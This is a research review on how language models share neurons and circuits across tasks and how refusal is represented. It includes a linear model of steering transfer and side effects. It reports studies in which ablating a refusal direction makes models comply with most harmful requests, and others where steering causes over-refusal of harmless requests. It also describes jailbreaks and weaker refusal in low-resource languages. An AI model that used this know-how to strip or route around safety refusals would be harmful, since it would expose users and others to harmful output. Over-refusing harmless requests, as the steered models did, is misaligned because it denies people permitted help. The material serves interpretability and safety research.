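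Han and colleagues also found that two tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure of similarity they used. But this extra overlap was much smaller when they controlled for sentence embeddings (a coefficient of 0.14) than when they controlled for cruder measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar content therefore probably explains some of the overlap, but not all of it.

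The prompt format may also explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. A neuron that helps process this template would be useful in all seven tasks without doing any of the physics. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), several of the tasks with the highest overlap had little in common except a multiple-choice format.

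### Neurons, heads and connections

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a much weaker division between language and other abilities. They compared five tasks about grammar and word meaning with five that require reasoning, factual recall or keeping track of a situation. Their five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, fewer than Han's.

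Hanna and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs. They added connections in order of estimated importance until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on the task, while all other connections carried activations from a different prompt. This test is stricter than ablation because it checks that the circuit is sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

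The median overlap was 15% between two language tasks and 11% between a language task and a non-language task. The name task, Colored Objects and a task about which box holds which object overlapped more, by 27% on average. So Merullo's two tasks still share circuitry in newer models. The 27% isn't directly comparable with Merullo's 78%, though, because the 27% measures overlap in connections and the 78% measures overlap in heads, and two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

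Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, and most of the connections that all tasks shared ran from one MLP to another, throughout the depth of the model. These shared connections are not necessarily a large general-purpose core, because each MLP contains thousands of neurons and different tasks may use different ones. They also don't account for most of the overlap between tasks. When Hanna and colleagues left them out, the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%.

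Their results conflict with Han's less than they seem to. A circuit that can do a task almost by itself has to include a lot of supporting machinery, whereas the top 0.1% of neurons are probably the most specialized. When Han and colleagues included the top 5%, overlap within domains was 1.4 times the overlap between domains, about the same ratio as 15% to 11%. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that both groups could be looking at the same kind of organization, with specialized neurons and a lot of shared supporting machinery.

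Hanna and colleagues also tested how well the circuit for one task performs another. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model in which every connection carries activations from the wrong prompt. The median score was 0.11 between two language tasks and 0.14 between two tasks of the other kind. For mixed pairs, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which kind of task the circuit came from. Circuits performed poorly on other tasks in every case, but they did better when the two tasks were of the same kind.

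An algorithm put all five language tasks in one group when it grouped tasks by these scores, but not when it grouped them by overlap. A plausible reason is that the Jaccard index gives crucial and marginal connections the same weight. Two tasks might share a few crucial connections and still have low overlap.

Overlap depends even more on the size of the parts being compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, under one of the methods, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs overlapped by 62% to 100% between any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models. Boolean logic and the name task had identical circuits. Circuits made of neurons overlapped by at most 19%, except between two closely related sets of science questions.

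The circuits made of whole heads and MLPs weren't very specific in their effects either. When they included at least 5% of these components, removing another task's circuit usually hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. So we should expect an intervention that removes whole heads or MLPs to affect many tasks, while one that targets neurons is more likely to be selective.

### Looking for a multiple-demand system

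Han and colleagues call their formal-reasoning domain "multiple demand", after the brain system that becomes active in almost any difficult task, but in their experiment the domain includes only arithmetic, logic and code. The physical and social tasks were also too hard for GPT-2, yet the large models did them mostly with other neurons, so the results don't show that one system serves every hard task.

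The experiment could easily have missed a neuron that tracked only difficulty, though. The two prompts in each pair are about equally hard, so such a neuron would have almost the same activation for both and score close to zero.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) searched more directly for a multiple-demand system. They used localizers, which pick out units by comparing their responses to two conditions, as neuroscientists do with fMRI. To find multiple-demand units, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To find units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten stories about an outdated photograph or map. They then set the most responsive 1% of units to zero.

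If the first set were a multiple-demand system, losing it should hurt performance more on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones. This clearly happened in only three of the ten models. The theory-of-mind units passed their own test in four of the ten.

A third localizer, which compared sentences with strings of made-up words, was far more successful. Ablating the units it found caused severe language problems in every model. With 1% of these units ablated, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". Ablating random units made little difference in any model.

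These language units seem to be much more general than Han's language neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without them can't understand its prompt, so it fails at any task. Ablating Han's language neurons lowered performance in the other domains by only half a point. Han's prompts differ in details such as "key" and "keys", so they pick out neurons that help settle a grammatical choice. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare sentences with gibberish, which could pick out anything a model needs to read.

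Hanna and colleagues suspect a less interesting explanation. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method that selects units by large differences in activity will tend to pick these, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model's performance on any task.

The problem with the other localizers seems to persist in larger models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested them on 11 language models and five models that also process images, the largest with 90 billion parameters. Ablating the top 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than ablating a random 1% or the 1% that responded least. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did the most damage.

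Jamaa and colleagues also found that the units from the arithmetic localizer mattered more for theory of mind than those from the theory-of-mind localizer. The more likely explanation is that the localizers failed to find the units that matter, since disabling random units did about as much damage as disabling the selected ones. A general system for hard tasks could also produce this result. Like brain scans, the localizers measure activity, which doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Han's method partly avoids this problem because attribution patching uses a gradient.

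AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, got clearer results from a model they trained to give neighboring units similar responses. It developed separate clusters for language and multiple demand, and a weaker one for theory of mind. This time they found the multiple-demand units by comparing mathematics problems with questions about stories, so the units may respond to mathematics rather than difficulty. Han and colleagues add that the study didn't test how much the three sets of units overlap.

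There is some evidence that many tasks depend on some of the same neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) identifies the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In some models, certain neurons appear on all seven lists, which would almost never happen by chance. These neurons are good candidates for general-purpose components, but they may not resemble the multiple-demand system. They might, for example, just put answers into the right format.

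### Refusal and deception

Neither refusal nor deception was among Han's 46 tasks. The closest was moral judgment. A model might read that Ali let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, then have to label this moral or immoral. Recognizing that a deception is wrong is a different task from deceiving someone, and the two could easily depend on different neurons.

No published study appears to have added either behavior to the battery since. The closest may be *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), which identifies 200 neurons each for refusal, recalling capital cities, and subject-verb agreement in small models. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, all three sets were concentrated in the last few layers. This is only weak evidence of sharing, because Han's four domains were also concentrated in the same layers but used largely different neurons there.

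The paper also compares each model with its version from before it was trained to follow instructions. Of the 200 refusal neurons in the Llama model, only 17 had been refusal neurons before this training, and in a Qwen model only 28 had been. The sets of neurons for capitals and verbs also changed a great deal, so an overlap between two tasks may not survive further training.

Refusal should be fairly easy to add to Han's battery. The method requires pairs of similar prompts that lead to different answers, and the first few words of a reply usually show whether the model is refusing. Deception would be harder to add because Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, but a model can mislead someone gradually over many sentences, each of which may be true.

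## How sharing determines transfer and side effects

Even without measurements for refusal and deception, we can work out what a given amount of sharing should imply. It is easiest to assume a linear model, in which effects add up and doubling an intervention's strength doubles its effect. Real language models are not linear, so the results are predictions to test.

### A linear example

This example is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let s, a, b and c be directions in activation space, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The model's response in each task depends on how far its activations lie along one combination of them, which the task "reads":

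- Case A, on which someone designs an intervention (malware requests, say), reads 0.8s + 0.6a.
- Case B, another case of the same behavior (hate speech), reads 0.6s + 0.8b.
- Task C, an ordinary task (arithmetic), reads 0.3s + 0.95c.

All three use s, so it is general-purpose. The other directions are task-specific.

Steering changes each response by the dot product of the added vector with the direction the task reads. If we steer along A's direction, the changes are:

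A: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.0

B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

C: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

About half of the effect transfers to B, and the side effect on C is about a quarter as large as the intended effect. Both happen entirely through s, so removing s from the steering vector eliminates both. Only 0.6a is left, which changes A by 0.36 and leaves B and C unchanged. Making the remaining vector 2.8 times larger would bring the change in A back to 1.0, but B still wouldn't change.

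Now suppose A and B share a direction t that C doesn't use, so that A reads 0.8t + 0.6a and B reads 0.6t + 0.8b. Steering along A's direction still moves A by 1.0 and B by 0.48, but C stays at 0. The intervention transfers to B without the side effect on C because t is behavior-wide.

A real behavior could easily use both kinds of direction. If A reads 0.48s + 0.64t + 0.6a and B reads 0.36s + 0.48t + 0.8b, steering along A's direction moves B by 0.48 and C by 0.14. If a designer can identify the general-purpose part, s, and remove it from the vector, steering no longer moves C. It still moves A by 0.77 and B by 0.31, so about a third of the transfer to B is lost.

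The sign of B's dependence on s also matters. If B read −0.6s + 0.8b, it would depend on s just as much, but steering would move it by −0.48, so a push that made the model less likely to write malware would make it more likely to write hate speech. The Jaccard index ignores sign, so the similarity between two probe directions or two steering directions is a more suitable measure here.

### Recovery after further training

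Developers often fine-tune a model again after a safety intervention, which may undo it. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyze linear models that learn one task after another. If a model has more parameters than it needs, training on a new task makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the task. For a task with a single direction of length one, this is:

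change in weights = (target response − current response) × the task's direction

In the first version of the example, suppose we subtract A's direction from the weights instead of adding it to the activations. The responses to A, B and C fall by 1.0, 0.48 and 0.24. We then train the model on C until its response to C is back to normal, which adds 0.24 times C's direction to the weights. This raises the response to A by 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06, so training on an ordinary task with no harmful examples has undone 6% of the intervention. Training on B would undo 0.48 × 0.48, or 23%.

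If A and B share t instead of s, training on C undoes none of the intervention's effect, because the intervention never changed C. Training on A undoes the whole effect in every version.

| What the intervention on A changes | Transfer to B | Side effect on C | Undone by training on B | Undone by training on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose direction (s) and a | 0.48 | 0.24 | 23% | 6% |
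| A behavior-wide direction (t) and a | 0.48 | 0 | 23% | 0% |
| Only a task-specific direction (a) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two-layer networks recover what they have been made to forget. Each network learned to recognize several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers made it forget one clause by running training in reverse, then trained it only on the others. The forgotten clause came back in 83% of runs when the clauses shared inputs, and in 46% when they shared none.

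Sharing made recovery more likely, but recovery also occurred without it, contrary to the table's prediction. This is possibly because a neuron in these networks can detect more than one clause, so clauses with separate inputs may still share neurons. Recovery also depended heavily on the removal method. When the researchers trained a new network to imitate the old one without the target clause, training on the other clauses brought the target clause back in at most 6% of runs. Overlap also mattered in language models, where *BLUR* (2025) found that harmless training data restored more of the removed knowledge when it overlapped more with the data used for unlearning.

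Evron and colleagues found that a linear model that learns two tasks in turn forgets most about the first when the two are moderately similar. If the tasks are nearly identical, the model already nearly fits the second, so its weights barely change. If they are unrelated, the changes don't affect the first. According to *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), this pattern holds only for models with enough spare parameters. In models with few to spare, the most dissimilar tasks cause the most forgetting. The side effects of fine-tuning therefore don't necessarily rise steadily with overlap.

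### Where the inference can fail

The example has no backup components. In a real model, backup components could make an intervention on a shared component seem to have little transfer and few side effects, even though every task uses that component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that one attention layer compensated for the loss of another, but it did not establish whether the same heads compensate in different contexts. If they don't, an intervention might work on malware requests and fail on hate speech for reasons unrelated to the component it targets.

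Compensation may be more predictable than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict, while some later components pushed against the correct verdict even before any ablation. As the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this opposition shrank in proportion. Ablating the main neurons therefore removes support for the answer but also some of the opposition to it, which looks like repair.

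Of the 81 later components tested, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the main signal. That ratio may not be typical, because the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The strength of each response correlated with a measure taken from the weights alone (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model), so it may be possible to estimate compensation before intervening. The proportional relationship held only within the normal range of activations, and strong steering can push activations well beyond that range.

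An intervention may also change only the gate that triggers a behavior, not the components that carry it out. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a gate in the middle layers that triggers refusal and later heads that amplify the signal. In one model, the gate directly contributes less than 1% of the output signal, yet knocking it out suppressed most of the later contributions that Frank tested. Disabling a gate could transfer to every request that passes through it without affecting ordinary tasks, just like an intervention on a behavior-wide direction. But the later components would remain, so further training might only have to repair the gate. Two cases can also share a detector and lead to different responses, since *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) finds that detecting a concept and acting on it are causally distinct.

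The same neurons can carry different patterns for different tasks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on tasks that included responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, ablating sets of directions produced a double dissociation between these two tasks (a score of 0.47), but ablating neurons did not (0). Counting shared neurons would therefore have predicted side effects that intervening on directions can largely avoid. They also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but they tested this by checking which sentences had similar activations, not by ablation.

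A component's influence on later components can also depend on the task, though the example keeps it fixed. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a list of links that were present or absent and asked about one of them. In two models, they added a vector that switched the question internally from the first link to the second without changing the text. Both models then answered the second question on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. Two attention heads the researchers followed then responded mostly to the second link. In another model, changing the written question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and nearly eliminated its influence on a different one. So the same push on the same head could have a large effect in case A and a small one in case B.

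A shared component may be necessary for two tasks but not sufficient for either. Ablating it would then stop both, but strengthening it might not produce either.

### A test with arithmetic

People who can solve "44 + 22" can also solve "forty-four plus twenty-two", but language models that can solve the first often can't solve the second. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used this gap to test whether shared circuitry predicts generalization. They tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in numerals, English, Spanish and Italian.

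For each format, the study used attribution patching to compare a problem with a version in which every plus was changed to a minus and vice versa. It measured how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to one version over its own answer to the other. This finds the neurons the model uses, even when it gets the problem wrong. The study then calculated the overlap between the top 1% of neurons for each verbal format and the top 1% for numerals.

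| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 14.5% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 7.8% | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 6.9% | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, at least in English and Spanish. With only 13 models, the correlations for the three languages aren't clearly different from one another, and most models did so badly in Italian that there was little variation to predict. Better training might raise both overlap and accuracy without one causing the other.

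The results for individual problems avoid that objection because they compare problems within the same model. De Varda and colleagues measured how much each verbal problem engaged the numeric circuit. The model almost always got the answer wrong when engagement was low, and it was more likely to be right but still often failed when engagement was high. Low engagement therefore predicts failure better than high engagement predicts success, as we would expect if engaging the circuit is close to necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient.

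They also intervened directly, by copying the numeric circuit's activations from one version of a verbal problem into a run on the other. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, this shifted the model's preference more on problems it had answered correctly than on those it had gotten wrong. So an intervention on neurons chosen using numerals carried over to words. But they didn't test whether the overlap between two formats predicts how far an intervention transfers between them.

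Two further checks, both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, show limits to the measure's usefulness. A circuit located using numeric problems the model got wrong predicted almost nothing about the verbal formats. By analogy, researchers should locate a refusal circuit using requests the model does refuse. The model's uncertainty about its next token, which is much easier to measure, predicted correct answers about as well as the circuit did in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

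Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found more sharing across arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. Overlap among the three formats peaked at the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Ablating the shared neurons badly damaged arithmetic in every format, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the performance, although the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact.

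They then took problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of the multiplication errors. Copying the activations of random neurons fixed almost none. This is strong evidence that the shared neurons represent much the same thing in each format, but weaker evidence that the model calculates in the same way, because some of these late layers already contain the answer and the transfer may have just copied it.

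Naganna and colleagues' results are compatible with the much lower overlaps that de Varda and colleagues found. Naganna and colleagues located neurons using only problems that the model solved, and the answers in all three formats were numerals. De Varda and colleagues included many problems that the model failed, and on those it may never have activated its usual arithmetic neurons.

A change of wording alone doesn't seem to require a new circuit. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found relatively similar circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words, but a different circuit for merely spelling out the same expression.

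### Overlap as a predictor in other tasks

Outside arithmetic, the evidence that overlap predicts transfer is mixed. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for 13 relations between statements, such as one being the reason for another. It found no correlation between the overlap of two circuits and how well one worked on the other's relation (r = −0.007). But every pair shared between 80 and 120 of their 200 connections, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect.

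In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the circuits for two variants of a task about which items belong together had an overlap of 46%. On one variant, its own circuit recovered 93% of the model's performance and the other variant's circuit recovered 39%, a shortfall of 54 points. In the opposite direction, the shortfall was 12 points. The Jaccard index and the dot product in the linear example are the same in both directions, so neither can predict this difference.

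Low overlap can be misleading too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement from different sets of sentences. The circuits contained different connections, yet those specific to one set worked almost as well on the others. Circuits from repeated samples of the same kind of sentence differed about as much, so noise in the method probably accounted for much of the difference.

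The evidence that overlap predicts side effects is better, though it comes from comparing types of circuit, not individual pairs of tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit did. The difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on the method, for circuits of whole heads and MLPs, which overlap heavily, and 27 to 29 points for neuron circuits, which overlap less.

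The paper also ablated only the heads and MLPs that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. In the linear example, this should damage the first task and spare the rest. It worked for addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25% on average. For the other five tasks, the ablation damaged other tasks at least as much as the targeted one.

However, the neuron circuits vary more from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLPs. Ablating those few neurons still substantially damaged performance on most tasks. Even so, a developer who picks neurons using a handful of malware requests may miss many of the neurons the model uses for the next request.

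## What different kinds of refusal share

Refusal at first looked much simpler than arithmetic or grammar. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found one direction that seemed to control refusal, computed from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga, writing that yoga could be dangerous.

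A behavior-wide component would control every refusal, but in some models the refusal direction was only part of the mechanism. After the ablation, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), but to only 23% with its default prompt. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 75% without a system prompt and 79% with its default one. Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons, such as when a question lacks a key detail or asks for something they can't do.

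### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six sets concern safety or policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, with requests for something it can't do and questions that treat it as a person. Two contain requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

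Joad and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They describe values of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. In Gemma, the median over all pairs is 0.57, but the values range from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain this spread, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.97 or more. The similarities between categories may be somewhat too high, because ten of the eleven sets used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

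The directions fall into two groups, one for safety and policy and one for requests the model can't answer. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the grouping, because each of the 11 sets covers many topics and they all include prompts about politics and law. The table shows the results of two interventions for seven of the categories in Gemma.

| Reason to refuse | Similarity to a general safety direction | Refusals left after ablating a safety direction | Most common explanation when steering along the category's own direction |
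|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.73 | 0% | Safety (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | Safety (72%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | Safety (100%) |
| Ambiguous request | 0.31 | 45% | Model's limits (92%) |
| Unsupported request | 0.30 | 45% | Model's limits (100%) |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% | Model's limits (100%) |
| Incomplete request | 0.13 | 34% | Unclear request (76%) |

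### Different directions, one trade-off

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that Gemma refused half of each set without steering. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of both sets. This similarity isn't very informative, since any two interventions that make a model refuse almost everything will look alike.

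The results at lower strengths are more convincing. At a strength of 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person had almost the same effect (100% and 66%), but only at a strength of 60. The two directions have a similarity of 0.41, yet they produce the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at different strengths.

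Pushing a model's activations along two different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose refusal depends on how far the activations lie along one control direction. Two other directions can be at right angles to each other while each is at 45 degrees to the control direction, a cosine similarity of 0.71. Pushing the activations 10 units along either one then moves them 7.1 units along the control direction. A direction less similar to the control direction would need a larger push to have the same effect.

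The trade-off varies somewhat between directions and models. With gentle steering in Llama, the safety directions raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44% to 56–60%, and refusal of harmless ones from 26% to 30–33%. The direction for incomplete requests raised refusal of harmful prompts by only two points and refusal of harmless ones by four. In Qwen, that direction had almost no effect even at full strength.

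The directions differ most in the explanation that comes with the refusal. One direction is for questions that treat the model as a person. When a model steered along it was asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that, as an AI, it wasn't capable of stealing. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect.

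### What ablation leaves behind

Ablating a safety direction gave a less uniform result than steering. It removed nearly all refusals about crime and hate speech, but refusal rates for the four categories outside safety mostly stayed between 30% and 50% across the three models. Joad and colleagues conclude that these refusals depend partly on other components. That seems right, but Gemma had refused all of these prompts before the ablation, so a direction found using only safety prompts still accounted for more than half of its refusals unrelated to safety. The fall in Llama and Qwen is harder to judge because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused.

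Similarity to the safety direction separates the two groups well in the table, but within the second group it doesn't track how many refusals each category lost. Incomplete requests have the lowest similarity, yet they lost more refusals than the other three categories.

Most directions from a single category also transferred poorly when ablated. On a pooled set of harmful and unanswerable requests, ablating any one of the 11 directions reversed at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals, and most reversed under 4%. Directions computed from a mixture of all the categories did better, reversing an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. The higher figures in the paper's summary, 70% to 87%, match the best results from several ways of choosing the prompts. In Qwen, however, ablating the XSTest direction alone reversed more than 70% of refusals.

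The geometry above suggests why adding a direction can cause every kind of refusal while removing it prevents so few. If a direction has a similarity of 0.7 to the control, removing it takes away only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of a signal that lies along the control. The remaining half may still be enough to trigger a refusal. An imprecise direction is therefore good enough for steering, where adding more of it can make up for the error, but not for ablation.

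This can't be the full explanation. The crime and hate-speech directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but ablating the crime direction reversed 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating the hate-speech direction reversed 0.4%. So even a very high cosine similarity doesn't reliably predict whether two ablations will have the same effect.

### A common core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of this common control. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and, ideally, a recognizable meaning. Researchers use it to try to recover the features that a model represents in superposition, with more features than dimensions.

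The dictionary for each layer of Gemma had 16,384 features. For each of the 11 categories, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they fired on prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered, then kept the top 1,000. In the layer they used for steering, about 1,170 features appeared on at least one of the 11 lists, and 893 appeared on all of them. The rest appeared on only some of the lists and seemed to reflect particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers.

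Steering with the top ten features for a category produced the same joint rise in refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects. This supports a common core plus category-specific additions. The size of the core is less certain, because few features fire on any one input. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many that barely distinguish the two sets of prompts, and those could be the same across lists. The overlap among the ten strongest features would be more informative.

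Some of the shared features are also hard to interpret. The researchers had a language model label each feature from the prompts that activated it most. Its label for feature 7137 was about missing attachments when the prompts came from all the categories, but about malware and doxxing when they came only from the crime set. The feature may have two unrelated functions, or a single one that neither label captures, such as marking requests that call for something other than a direct answer.

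### Recognizing harm and refusing

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the model both recognizes the harmful requests as harmful and refuses them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Steering along their harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along their refusal direction tended to make models refuse without reversing their judgment of whether the request was harmful.

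The two directions also appear in different places. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports that Zhao and colleagues extracted the harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the tokens between the instruction and the reply. This order suggests that the model first assesses the request and then uses that assessment to decide how to respond.

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that a model may refuse a request it represents as harmless. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two processes are separable, and proposes fine-tuning that ties them together to make models safer. Producing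 harmful text is a separate process from both, as the next section explains.

Zhao's result fits with what Joad and colleagues found. A request can be criminal, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and recognizing each problem takes different information. These assessments can be separate even if they all end by activating the same control.

### Refusal across languages

Translation is a good test of this account because it changes the wording of a request but not whether the model should refuse it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. They computed refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each in three models. The models complied with around 90% or more of harmful requests in almost every language, whichever language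 the direction came from. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

Even before any intervention, the models refused more often in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 2% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Japanese and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poor recognition of harm. They measured how well the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separated, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. But Llama refuses far more reliably in German than in Yoruba, so this measure can't explain all of the differences.

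Yoruba was the only language in the study with very little training data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after she ablated a direction derived from each language.

| Language of the requests | Before ablation | English direction | Belarusian direction | Bashkir direction | Tajik direction |
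|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | 93% | 6% | 33% |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 96% | 44% | 72% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 90% | 72% | 89% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 92% |

The high figures in the bottom two rows are easy to misread because the model already complied with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, which left little room for an increase. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing each rise by the largest rise possible. On this measure, the English direction still had a large effect in all four languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had almost no effect on requests in those two languages, and the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more.

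Ivanova concludes that directions from these two languages don't reliably change refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, about 63% of the possible rise, and from 5% to 33% in English. Transfer from languages in which the model rarely refuses was weaker but not absent.

A direction found using Bashkir prompts may be poor because the model refuses so few of them. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts then reveals little about refusal, just as de Varda and colleagues learned little from arithmetic problems that the model got wrong.

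The control does seem to work in these languages. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can refuse in both languages, but harmful requests don't usually trigger a refusal. Ivanova tested only one model, used machine translations that no native speaker checked, and counted any reply other than a refusal as compliance, including a confused one.

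### Why refusal depends on so few directions

The usual way of training models to refuse may help create a control shared by different kinds of refusal. Refusals in training data often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that this repetition concentrates refusal in few directions. Training makes the first word of each sample answer more likely by moving the model's final activations towards that word's direction, so refusals that start with the same word all push the activations in much the same way.

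Labunets measures the variety of opening words by a quantity called stable rank, which in this case has a simple formula:

stable rank of the opening words = 1 / share of refusals that begin with the most common word

One measure of how much refusals vary in their first word equals 1 if they all begin with the same word and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 words. A more general form measures how widely a set of activations spreads over different directions. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, the measure was only about 1 to 3 for refusals.

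To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different opening words, and compared versions that refused about equally often. With more varied openings, refusal spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. The effect was partial, and Labunets didn't test ablating several directions at once.

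Repeated wording could also explain why refusals given for different reasons have so much in common, since "I can't" is a natural way to begin most of them. But it is unlikely to be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions for refusals in English, German and Thai, which start with different words.

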